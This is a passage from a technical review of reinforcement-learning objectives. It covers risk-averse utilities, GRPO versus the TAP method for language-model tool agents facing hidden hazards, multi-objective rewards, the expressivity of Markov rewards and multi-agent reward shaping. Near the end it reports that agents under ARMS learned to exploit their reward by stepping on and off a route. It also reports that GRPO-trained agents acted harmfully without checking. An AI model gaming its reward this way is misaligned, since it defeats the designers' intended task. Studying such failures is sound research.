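| Entropic utility, β = −1.5 | Fourth | A sure 20 |

When the discount factor for a reward after t steps is 1/(1 + t) instead of 0.8ᵗ, the first agent switches to a nearer target and the two cautious agents switch to farther ones.

Agents that learn their policies show similar effects. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), agents trained with a smaller τ entered fewer craters and switched from a short corridor to a longer route at a τ of around 0.5 to 0.6. In *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026), three risk-averse algorithms all learned the longer, safer path in a maze and beside a cliff.

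The designers of such tests usually make sure that the safest route differs from the one with the highest average return. This can be necessary because, as *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) explains, agents in some common test environments could collect high returns by wandering near their starting point, which made it hard to tell what cautious behaviour would look like. The results therefore show that the algorithms can find a safe route when there is a clear one, but they are weaker evidence about messier tasks.

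A cautious objective also depends on good estimates of the risk. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes a simulated driving task with a direct route of 91 steps and a safe detour of 136. The direct route crosses 12 hazardous squares, each with a 1.2% chance of a crash, so the total risk of a crash is 13.5%. The agents learned from a fixed set of observations.

An agent that maximised expected reward always took the direct route and crashed in about 13% of runs. An agent that used CVaR with the same estimates of danger did no better when it had 67 or fewer observations of each hazardous square. With 90 observations, it still crossed the hazard in 73% of training runs. It became safe only with 167 observations, which included an average of two crashes per square. A third agent, which considered a range of plausible crash probabilities instead of a single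 estimate, was safe however few observations it had.

### Language-model agents and rare harm

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied an entropic objective to language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The users' requests were harmless, but in roughly a tenth of cases a hidden fact made it harmful to act on the request directly. Checking first almost always prevented the harm, but it slightly reduced the reward every time.

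The paper compares its method, TAP, with GRPO, a common policy-gradient method for language models. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times. It gives each attempt a score z by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then makes attempts with positive scores more likely. TAP starts with the same z but gives each attempt a weight proportional to e^(−2z), so the worst attempts get the most weight. The weights add up to 1, and each attempt's final score is 1 − n × weight, where n is the number of attempts in the group.

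An invented group of eight attempts shows the difference.

| Attempt | Number | Reward | GRPO score | TAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly, no harm | 5 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Checks first | 2 | 0.6 | −0.08 | 0.94 |
| Acts directly, causes harm | 1 | −1 | −2.55 | −6.81 |

Under GRPO, the six direct attempts have a combined score of about +0.15 and the two careful ones −0.15, so training on this group makes the model slightly more likely to act without checking. Under TAP, the direct attempts total about −1.9 and the careful ones +1.9.

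The next table gives results for two of the three models that Dong and colleagues trained. "Harm" is the share of runs with a hidden hazard in which the model caused harm, and "completion" is the share of runs without a hazard in which it finished the task. SafeTask and CAPE-Bench are sets of test tasks.

| Model and training | SafeTask harm | SafeTask completion | CAPE-Bench harm | CAPE-Bench completion |
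|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 91.6% | 96.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to be cautious | 85.5% | 96.2% | 35.5% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, TAP | 66.5% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B, before training | 84.8% | 88.2% | 34.4% | 66.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, told to be cautious | 80.0% | 86.9% | 37.6% | 71.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, GRPO | 99.3% | 98.9% | 86.1% | 84.6% |
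| OLMo-3-7B, TAP | 81.6% | 94.1% | 27.9% | 74.6% |

GRPO made both models more harmful than they were before training, and TAP made them less harmful. The benefit varied a lot. TAP eliminated harm for Qwen on CAPE-Bench, but for OLMo on SafeTask it lowered harm by only about 3 points, slightly less than prompting the model to be cautious did. OLMo also completed fewer tasks with TAP than with GRPO.

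A larger penalty for harm did not work as well. When Dong and colleagues multiplied the negative rewards by 4 and by 8 under GRPO, most runs with a hidden hazard still ended in a violation. This is partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which a larger penalty also increases. In a group of eight with one harmful attempt, that attempt's score cannot fall below −√7, or about −2.65, and in the invented example it is already −2.55. In groups where no harm occurs, the penalty has no effect, and checking still scores worse than acting directly.

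This result depends on how GRPO rescales rewards. With unscaled rewards, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, a larger penalty could make the agent favour checking. The experiment therefore does not prove that a designer must change the objective to get a cautious agent.

TAP's own rescaling, which divides by the spread, keeps the model's caution from fading as its attempts become more alike during training. But it also removes the difference between large and small stakes, so the model is equally cautious about both.

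### Several rewards: before or after the average

Some agents receive several rewards at each step, such as one for speed and one for safety. The return G is then a list of totals, one for each reward, and the utility function U combines them into one number. The designer can apply U to each run's return and then average the results, which gives E[U(G)], or average the returns first and then apply U, which gives U(E[G]).

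With a single reward and an increasing U, applying U to the expected total ranks policies exactly as expected return does. With several rewards, the choice between applying U before or after taking the expectation can reverse which of two policies ranks higher, for example when U is the product of two reward totals.

| Policy | E[U(G)] | U(E[G]) |
|---|---|---|
| Always (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |
| (10, 0) or (0, 10), with equal probability | 0 | 25 |

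Every run of the lottery leaves one total at 0, so the product is always 0. But the lottery's average return is (5, 5), whose product is 25. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a similar reversal. The two methods always agree if U is a weighted sum.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) suggests when to use each. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about its average speed and power use, so U(E[G]) is appropriate. A patient who will undergo a treatment once cares about that one result, which calls for E[U(G)]. A third option is to apply U to each step's rewards and add up the results. This suits harm that happens all at once, such as an injury in a collision.

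A month-long work schedule for three employees who handle toxic substances illustrates the difference. Harm rises steeply above a dose of about 25 in a day or 400 in a month.

- With a utility for each day, employees stayed on the tasks that matched their skill. The most skilled one received about 17.5 a day, which is safe by the daily limit but adds up to 525 over 30 days.
- With E[U(G)] for each month, employees rotated, and everyone's monthly dose stayed near 400, though some exceeded the daily limit at times.
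- With U(E[G]), the two most skilled employees rotated to keep their own doses down, and the least skilled one took on much more of the exposure.

Mertens and colleagues used only three random seeds per objective and a different learning algorithm for each, so some of the difference may come from the algorithms.

An agent needs to remember its past rewards here too. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which an agent receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) by chance and then chooses which of the two to add. The utility is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that remembers its first reward can always choose the other one and reach (4, 4), for a utility of 4. An agent that sees only its current state chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2.

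The agent therefore needs to observe its rewards even after training, which may be impractical if measuring them requires special sensors. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards instead. In this example, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), which does not help the agent choose. If another route always gives (3, 3), an agent without access to the true rewards should take that route and get a utility of 3. Vamplew and Foale recommend training the agent with the predicted rewards from the start if the true ones will be missing later. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) developed a planning method for E[U(G)] that tracks both the time and the accumulated rewards.

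Shaping extends to problems with several rewards, with the same weakness as before. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that potential-based bonuses don't change the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that no other policy can beat on one reward without doing worse on another. If the potential is zero where runs end, shaping subtracts the same list of numbers, Φ(s₀), from every policy's expected returns, so comparisons between policies stay the same.

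They tested this on a game in which a submarine trades off search time against the value of the treasure it finds. In a version where their algorithm could learn all ten policies on the front, it found all ten whether it used no shaping, a good potential or a poor one. The good potential sped up learning and the poor one slowed it.

But a designer who uses a non-linear utility to choose from the front may choose a different policy after shaping. For example, suppose the utility is the product of the two returns, and one policy returns (4, 4) while another returns (10, 1). The designer chooses the first, by 16 to 10. A start potential of (0, −10) changes the returns to (4, 14) and (10, 11), so the designer chooses the second, by 110 to 56. Both policies are still on the front, and a start potential of (0, 0) would have left the choice unchanged.

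## Which changes of objective a reward function can express

A designer can make an agent cautious by applying a utility function to its total reward. Changing the reward function instead is equivalent if an agent that maximises expected total reward under the new function would rank policies in the same order as the cautious agent. Whether such a reward function exists depends largely on how much of the agent's history it can use as input.

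### Rewards for histories and utilities for worlds

*Utility versus Reward function* (Armstrong, 2018) compares reward functions and utility functions in a very general form. A reward function gives a number to each *history*, the list of everything the agent has done and observed so far, and the agent receives a reward at every step. A utility function gives one number to a whole *world*, which includes the agent's complete history, and the agent never receives that number.

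If the agent knows how many steps it will take, a designer can convert a reward function into a utility function and vice versa. To get a utility function, the designer sets each world's utility to the sum of the rewards along its history. To get a reward function, the designer picks any policy as a baseline and rewards the agent after each step with the change in expected utility, calculated as if the agent would follow the baseline from then on.

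Suppose the baseline's expected utility is 5 at the start of a two-step run and 8 after the first step, and the final utility is 6. The agent receives rewards of 3 and then −2, which add up to 6 − 5 = 1. The agent can't affect the 5, so maximising the total reward also maximises the utility. Like a potential-based bonus, a different baseline changes when the rewards arrive but not which policy is best.

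In runs that never end, every bounded, discounted reward function still has a matching utility function, but converting a utility function into a reward function can fail. In Armstrong's example, the utility is 1 if the agent chooses action A forever and 0 if it ever chooses B. If the baseline policy chooses B, the expected utility is 0 after every history, so the agent never receives a reward and has no reason to prefer A.

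A baseline that always chooses A does work here, because the agent gets a penalty the first time it chooses B. But that penalty must grow without limit over time to offset discounting. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for first choosing B after 50 steps must be 1/0.9⁵⁰, or about 194.

Armstrong's equivalence also requires an agent that can calculate every expected utility exactly. Armstrong suggests that, in practice, utility functions are most useful when the designer knows which outcomes are best, and reward functions when the designer knows which immediate moves are best.

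### A price for every visit

Most algorithms use *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current step and not on the earlier history. These can express much less. Let m(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return, J, is then

J = Σ R(s, a) m(s, a).

A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward multiplied by its expected discounted number of visits. This sum is linear in the visits, so a reward on states and actions can't make one visit worth more because of what the agent did elsewhere.

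*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-state example of a goal that this rules out. In a simple version, a car drives round a loop with two stretches of road. On each stretch it can keep left (a) or keep right (b), and either way it moves to the other stretch. The designer wants the car to keep to the same side on both stretches but doesn't mind which side.

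Write ab for the policy of keeping left on stretch 1 and right on stretch 2. The car's choices do not affect where it goes, so the discounted numbers of visits to the two stretches, m₁ and m₂, are the same for every policy:

J(aa) + J(bb) = m₁R(1, a) + m₂R(2, a) + m₁R(1, b) + m₂R(2, b) = J(ab) + J(ba).

If aa and bb were both better than ab and ba, the left-hand sum would be larger than the right-hand one. No reward on these states and actions can therefore express the goal. (Abel and colleagues ask for different actions in the two states, which is the same problem with the action names swapped in one state.)

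A reward can meet weaker demands. Rewarding the car for keeping left makes aa the best policy, which is enough if the designer doesn't mind that bb comes last. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer can make any single deterministic policy the best one by giving a reward of 1 for each action that policy would take and −1 for every other action.

Whether a reward function can express a goal depends on whether the goal is defined as a single policy or as a ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prefer the ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

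Abel and colleagues also tested how often the problem arises. They generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether some reward made exactly those policies best. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment.

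### Recording the past in the state

The car's problem disappears if the state also records which side the car kept to on the previous stretch. The designer can then give a reward of 1 whenever the car keeps to the same side as before. The policies aa and bb receive this reward on every step after the first, and ab and ba never receive it.

The same approach works for a utility function applied to the total reward. Let the state include w, the reward collected so far. When the agent would have received r, the designer pays it

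U(w + r) − U(w)

instead. Without discounting, these payments add up to U(G) − U(0). U(0) is a constant, so an agent that maximises the expected sum of the payments also maximises E[U(G)]. With the square root as the utility, an agent that earns 4 and then 5 receives √4 − √0 = 2 and then √9 − √4 = 1, for a total of √9 = 3. The cautious objective has become an ordinary reward on a larger state.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the general version, in which the reward at each step is the change in the utility of the entire history so far. For E[U(G)], the agent needs to remember only the running total of the original rewards.

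This rewriting also shows where a designer can safely add a shaping bonus. A bonus added to r passes through U and can make a cautious agent gamble, as in the square-root lottery. If the designer instead adds a potential-based bonus to the payment U(w + r) − U(w), the usual guarantee applies, provided that every run ends in a state where the potential is zero.

### What the larger state costs

An agent on a 25-by-25 grid has 625 states. If its total reward can be any whole number from 0 to 100, including that total in the state raises the number of states to 63,125. An agent that stores values in a table then has to learn the value of each square separately for each total.

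The agent must also observe its rewards after training, which Vamplew and Foale identified as a practical obstacle. If the learning algorithm discounts rewards, the designer has to divide the reward at step t by γᵗ to cancel the discount. The state must then also include the time, and the rewards can grow without limit, like the penalty in Armstrong's example.

Some utilities depend on the whole history, not just on a total. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are over a million ten-step histories. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the whole history.

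Skalse and Abate proved that the extra memory is generally necessary. If two Markov reward functions rank every conceivable run in the same way and γ is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. A Markov reward function therefore cannot turn G into √G or into any of the standard risk-averse utilities.

Skalse and Abate's theorem takes into account runs that are impossible in the actual environment, and they describe an exception when only possible runs matter. If the environment branches like a tree, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines how much reward the agent has collected. They object that writing a reward function for this case takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the function would not carry over to another environment. Recording w avoids this objection because it only requires adding up the rewards as they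 arrive.

### Goals that more memory cannot express

Some goals cannot be expressed as an expected return, no matter how much information the state records. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, and give five axioms that these preferences must satisfy for the goal to be expressible as an expected return. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

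- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true when each is mixed with the same chance of C, and the reverse also holds.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

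These four conditions guarantee a utility for every history, and so a reward that depends on the history, but they exclude some goals that people might reasonably have. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward function cannot represent values that can't be compared or traded off against each other.

The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, makes a Markov reward possible. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by a discount γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. The utility u then satisfies

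u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward and a discount of this kind can represent preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all five axioms.

The discount here can vary from step to step, which allows one kind of caution without extra memory. If rewards are never negative and β is below zero, the exponential utility 1 − e^(βG) fits the equation when each step with reward r is given a reward of 1 − e^(βr) and a discount of e^(βr). With β = −0.1, a reward of 2 followed by a reward of 3 gives 0.181 + 0.819 × 0.259 = 0.393, which is 1 − e^(−0.5). Skalse and Abate's theorem assumes a fixed discount, so it excludes exponential utility.

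Goals with constraints can violate independence. Suppose a delivery company wants the highest average profit among plans whose average safety score is not negative.

| Plan | Average profit | Average safety score | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 10 | −1 | No |
| C | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A or C, with equal probability | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B or C, with equal probability | 5 | 0 | Yes |

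The company prefers A to B, but it prefers the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C. An expected return can't produce this reversal, because the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts. If A is worth more than B, the mixture of A and C must be worth more than the mixture of B and C.

Skalse and Abate found a similar limit for agents with several rewards. If a goal ranks policies by their expected returns on each reward, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only when some weighted sum of the rewards does. For example, no single Markov reward can express the goal of maximising the smallest expected return, except in special cases such as when one return is always the smallest. Extra memory does not remove the limit, because the ranking depends on averages over many runs, which a single run does not contain.

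Penalising variance causes a subtler problem, because the best choice can then depend on rewards the agent has already received. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Suppose the objective is the average total minus four times its variance. If the agent always chooses the opposite of what it received first, its total is always 1, so it scores 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, so it scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Bowling and colleagues say that adding information to the state solves the problem.

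A reward on this larger state can make the right policy best, but it doesn't reproduce the objective. To stop the agent from choosing 1 when it has already received 1 by chance, the reward must rank a total of 2 below a total of 1, even though a certain 2 is better than a certain 1 under the original objective. If the designer reused this reward in a task where the agent could be sure of getting 2, the agent might turn down the 2.

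### When two rewards state the same objective

Two different reward functions can lead an agent to the same choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes preserve the set of best policies and several other properties. They left open which changes preserve the ranking of all policies, and Skalse and Abate (2022) answered that question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The table gives the results for a fixed environment and omits changes to rewards that the agent can never receive.

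| What must stay the same | Which changes to the reward are allowed |
|---|---|
| The set of best policies | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| The ranking of all policies | Potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its average |
| The ranking of all gambles over runs | Multiplication by a positive number, and potential-based shaping with the same potential at every start state |
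| The exact return of every run | Potential-based shaping with a potential of zero at every start state |

The first row allows very large changes. If an agent chooses once among options worth 10, 9 and 0, the designer can change these values to 10, 0 and 9. The best option stays the same, but an agent that fails to find it will now prefer what used to be the worst option.

A designer who changes the values in this way has to know which option is best. A bonus that works for every task must meet a stricter standard. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that if a fixed bonus preserves the best policies whatever the task reward, it also preserves the whole ranking of policies. This is because when the task reward is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good, and they must remain so once the designer adds the bonus. The bonus therefore adds the same amount to every policy's expected return,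 whatever the task reward.

Moving reward between next states can add a risk that a cautious agent would want to avoid, and the third row no longer allows it. A designer who plans to apply an arbitrary utility function to the return needs the last row. This is why setting the potential to zero at every start state solved the problem in the square-root lottery.

Two reward functions that agree in one environment may disagree in another. Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 in both rooms, and another gives 2 in the first room and 0 in the second, so the action is worth 1 on average under both. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to the second room, it is worth 1 under the first function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that this disagreement can be arbitrarily large for any action whose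 consequences change. Potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive number, however, preserve the ranking of policies in every environment with the same discount factor.

Some goals depend directly on what the environment makes possible. Skalse and Abate give the example of instructing an agent always to be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. They proved that an ordinary reward can express such a goal in any one environment, but that no single reward can express it in all of them. For a robot in a building, the designer could list every room the robot cannot return from and penalise entering those rooms. If someone then fits a door that locks behind the robot, the list is out of date and the designer has to write a new reward, even though the instruction has not changed.

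## Shaping rewards for several learners at once

A new door in a building can make a robot's reward function outdated. When several agents learn together, such changes happen constantly because each agent is part of the others' environment.

### Games and Nash equilibria

A *stochastic game* extends the reinforcement-learning problem to several agents. At each step every agent picks an action, the combination of actions determines the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. The agents' policies together form a *joint policy*.

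The best policy for one agent now depends on what the others do, and they usually cannot all get their highest return at once. Designers therefore often aim for a *Nash equilibrium*, a joint policy from which no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy.

An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the table gives the row player's payoff first.

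| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's reward is 1 higher for defecting than for cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the players meet only once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would do better if both cooperated.

### Why each agent's problem keeps changing

The simplest way to train several agents is to give each one a single-agent algorithm, such as Q-learning, and let it treat the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* that this is correct only while the other agents' policies stay fixed.

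Suppose two agents each pick action *a* or *b*, and both earn 10 if they match and lose 10 if they don't. If one agent picks *a* 90% of the time, *a* is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the other. If the first agent later picks *a* 10% of the time, *a* is worth −8 to the other, whose old estimate is now wrong by 16 even though the rules are the same. The standard proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes an environment with fixed probabilities, so it does not cover these agents.

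### The invariance theorem for several agents

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged.

A joint policy is an equilibrium if no agent can increase its return by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. With the others' policies fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so its bonuses telescope to −Φ(s₀) whichever policy it follows. Shaping therefore subtracts the same number from the agent's return under every policy, and a joint policy is an equilibrium with shaping exactly when it is one without.

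The designer can shape the rewards of one agent or all of them, and can give each agent its own potential function. The single-agent theorem's conditions on the discount factor and on final states still apply.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also proved the converse, that any bonus that is not potential-based changes the equilibria of some game. Their example is a game in which only the first player's actions have any effect, which reduces it to the single-agent case.

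### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Wiewiora's result also holds for several learners, so shaping an agent's rewards has the same effect as raising its initial Q-values. In a game with several equilibria, these values affect how fast the agents learn and can also determine which equilibrium they reach.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two Q-learning agents. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which earns 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent picks a or b, and they earn 10 if their choices match or −10 if they don't. The helpful potential is 5 at the start, 10 on the risky route and 15 after a match. The misleading potential assigns the 15 to a mismatch instead. They trained each pair of agents for 100,000 episodes and repeated every experiment 100 times.

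| Shaping | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match on the risky route, 72% of the time |
| Helpful potential | To match, 100% of the time |
| Misleading potential | To take the safe route; they never learned to match |
| Bonus for mismatches, not potential-based | To mismatch |

With the misleading potential, the agents receive 5 for entering the risky route and 5 more for a mismatch, but lose 15 when the run ends. These changes total −5 on every route, so a mismatch is still a bad result. The last bonus gives 10 for the risky route and 30 for a mismatch, with no later deduction. A mismatch is then worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and a match 20, so this bonus changes the game the agents are playing.

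Agents with the misleading potential settled on a policy after 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took 29,000. Fast convergence is therefore weak evidence of good shaping when there are several equilibria.

Devlin and Kudenko count the safe route as an equilibrium, but whether it is one depends on what the second agent would do on the risky route. If the second agent would pick the same action there more than 95% of the time, the first agent could take the risky route, match that action, and earn more than 9 on average.

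### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Potential-based shaping cannot produce cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With a starting potential of −2 and no discounting, for example, shaping adds 2 to every payoff, so defecting still yields 1 more than cooperating. A bonus of 2 for cooperating alone would change the game so that cooperating is the better choice.

Repeated play offers more possibilities if the players remember the last round. A strategy called *Pavlov* cooperates if both players made the same move last time, and defects otherwise. With γ = 0.9, two Pavlov players who always cooperate each get a return of 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. A player who defects once gets 4, then 1 while both defect, and then cooperation resumes:

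4 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × 30 = 29.2.

Two Pavlov players are in equilibrium because neither gains by defecting. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, with a return of 10 each. Since the game already has both equilibria, a potential can steer agents towards the better one.

Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman used potentials in this way in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008). They checked all 16 deterministic strategies that remember one round, and found three that are each an equilibrium when both players use the same one, whatever happened in the previous round. These are Pavlov, always defecting, and "grim", which cooperates only if both players cooperated last time. Pavlov earned by far the most when players occasionally moved at random.

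They set the potential of each state to its value under Pavlov. If we ignore random moves, this value is 30 after the players make the same move and 28 after they make different moves. Suppose both players have just cooperated and the other is about to cooperate again. Defecting would give a shaped reward of 4 + 0.9 × 28 − 30 = −0.8, and cooperating would give 3 + 0.9 × 30 − 30 = 0. Without shaping, the immediate rewards are 4 and 3, which favour defecting.

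Babes and colleagues wanted an agent that could lead an adaptive opponent into cooperation and also exploit a fixed one, so they tested it against an ordinary Q-learner and against a player that always cooperates, from whom it could earn 4 per round by defecting. Each of the 1,000 runs lasted 40,000 rounds. The table shows average rewards over the last 5,000 rounds.

| Strategy | Against Q-learner, lower quartile | Against Q-learner, median | Against Q-learner, upper quartile | Against constant cooperator, median |
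|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 3.00 |
| Tit for tat (copy the last move) | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Q-learning | 1.51 | 2.78 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
| Q-learning with shaping | 2.25 | 2.79 | 2.81 | 3.97 |

Shaping mostly helped in the runs that would otherwise have gone badly. The median hardly changed, and the upper quartile was slightly lower. The potential also raises all the starting values to around 30, far above the 10 that constant mutual defection is worth. High starting values encourage exploration, which may account for some of the benefit. A comparison with a potential that was equally high in every state would have shown how much.

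The method also depends on how fast the opponent learns. If the opponent adapts too slowly, the shaped agent adapts to it instead of leading it. The method also requires that a cooperative equilibrium exists. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 4 to 5, a single defection against Pavlov is worth 30.2, more than the 30 from cooperating. The players then need two rounds of memory to sustain cooperation.

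### Paying each agent for its own contribution

In a team, the agents share a goal, but the team's reward does not show which of them earned it. Matarić's robots dealt with this by broadcasting their rewards to their neighbours. A *difference reward* instead compares the team's result with what it would have been without a given agent:

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(without agent i).

Here G is the team's reward. Suppose agents A and B can each observe one of two sites, worth 5 and 1, and a second observer at the same site adds nothing. A is already at the better site.

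| B's choice | Team reward G | B's local reward, for what it observes | B's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join A at the better site | 5 | 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Go to the other site | 6 | 1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

The local reward encourages B to duplicate A's work. The difference reward and the team reward both favour the other site, but in a large team the team reward also varies with everyone else's choices. The difference reward removes most of that noise.

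*A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Transformations in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Mannion, Duggan and Howley, 2017) gives a short proof that the two rewards rank an agent's actions in the same order in any state. The team's result without agent i doesn't depend on what agent i does, so D subtracts the same number from the reward for each of agent i's actions.

This proof covers only the rewards of a single step. Over several steps, an agent can affect what its teammates can do later. Suppose B can block A's path and then contribute 2 while A contributes nothing, or let A through and contribute 1 while A contributes 10. The team gets 2 in the first case and 11 in the second. But B's difference reward is higher if it blocks A (2 − 0 = 2) than if it doesn't (11 − 10 = 1), because removing B from the later step does not undo the earlier block. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues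 acknowledge in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2014) that difference rewards must change the equilibria of some problems, since they are not potential-based.

Difference rewards and potential-based shaping can be combined in two ways. The first keeps the team reward and uses G(without agent i) as agent i's potential, which preserves the equilibria of the original game and doesn't require a potential designed by hand. The second adds an ordinary potential-based bonus to the difference reward, which preserves the equilibria of the game with difference rewards.

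In one test, 100 agents each chose one of five sections of a beach. A section with x agents adds x·e^(−x/7) to the team's total, which is highest at x = 7. Spreading the agents evenly gives a total of about 5.7. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, for a total of about 10.3. An agent in the crowd rewarded only for how pleasant its own section is would leave, and if all of them did, the good sections would fill up. Under the difference reward, moving to a section with seven agents would lower the agent's reward by about 0.02, so it stays.

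Agents that received the difference reward and a potential-based bonus learned 23.8 times faster than agents that received the difference reward alone. But the potential assigned each agent a place in the best arrangement based on its number, so the designers had largely supplied the solution.

A second test used less prior knowledge. Four agents had to observe four sites on a 100-by-100 grid, and the potential increased with distance from the centre, where the agents started. Adding this potential to the difference reward improved performance by 196%. The difference reward alone did worse than local rewards in this test. The automatic potential improved on the plain team reward in both tasks.

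Calculating D requires knowing what the team would have earned without the agent. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021) showed in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that a network can learn to estimate the reward function when it is unknown. Other methods, such as COMA, assign credit inside the learning algorithm. COMA compares an agent's action with its alternatives when updating the policy but leaves the reward unchanged, so Bahrpeyma does not count it as reward shaping.

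### Generating the extra rewards automatically

Designing potentials by hand takes knowledge that a designer may not have. Devlin and Kudenko's *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* was an early attempt to automate this, deriving potentials from a formal description of what each action requires and changes. Recent methods also use the structure of the task, or get the extra reward from a trained model.

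*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies teams that receive a reward only when every member has finished its own task. An automaton, a kind of flow chart, describes each task. Each agent also receives a bonus based on a potential, which depends on whether the agent has completed its own task. The bonus gives the agent feedback before its teammates finish, and its form preserves the equilibria. Tests with and without the bonus indicated that it was crucial for learning the best policies.

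Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MARS-RA*, get their potential from a model that interprets images and text. The model compares two robots' camera views to estimate which robot is contributing more to the team. A statistical model turns many of these comparisons into scores, which the method rescales so that the active robots' potentials add up to 1. They tested the method on teams of two to four simulated robots that passed through a gate, herded sheep or collected a ball, with robots sometimes joining or leaving partway through. It outperformed the alternatives they tested, and its results improved when the comparisons between robots were more accurate.

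Because the potentials always add up to 1, the bonuses of a fixed group of robots add up to γ − 1 at every step before the end. Shaping therefore moves credit between robots without giving the team a larger total bonus for doing well. The equilibrium guarantee comes from Devlin and Kudenko's later theorem on potentials that change over time, so it holds even if the model's judgements are wrong.

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the task reward altogether. It trains a network to give an agent a reward at every step, based on what the agent observes and does. The network compares pairs of short stretches of experience and learns to give the higher total to the stretch that earned more task reward. All the agents share this network. In the experiments, 8 to 32 agents had to reach a series of goals on a crowded grid. They earned 0.01 for each step onto a marked route, but received these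 rewards only once every 20 steps.

When 32 agents learned independently, those using ARMS earned a total reward of 2,072, compared with 1,077 for those using a distance-based potential and 1,023 for those without shaping. But at the original exploration setting, the 32 agents in a typical ARMS team together reached only about 2.6 goals in 256 steps. Agents could earn the task reward by repeatedly stepping on and off the route, and ARMS helped them learn to do this. With much more exploration, the team reached about 30 goals. It also had fewer collisions on new maps, at 4.3 per step against 6.6 with the potential and 7.8 without shaping.

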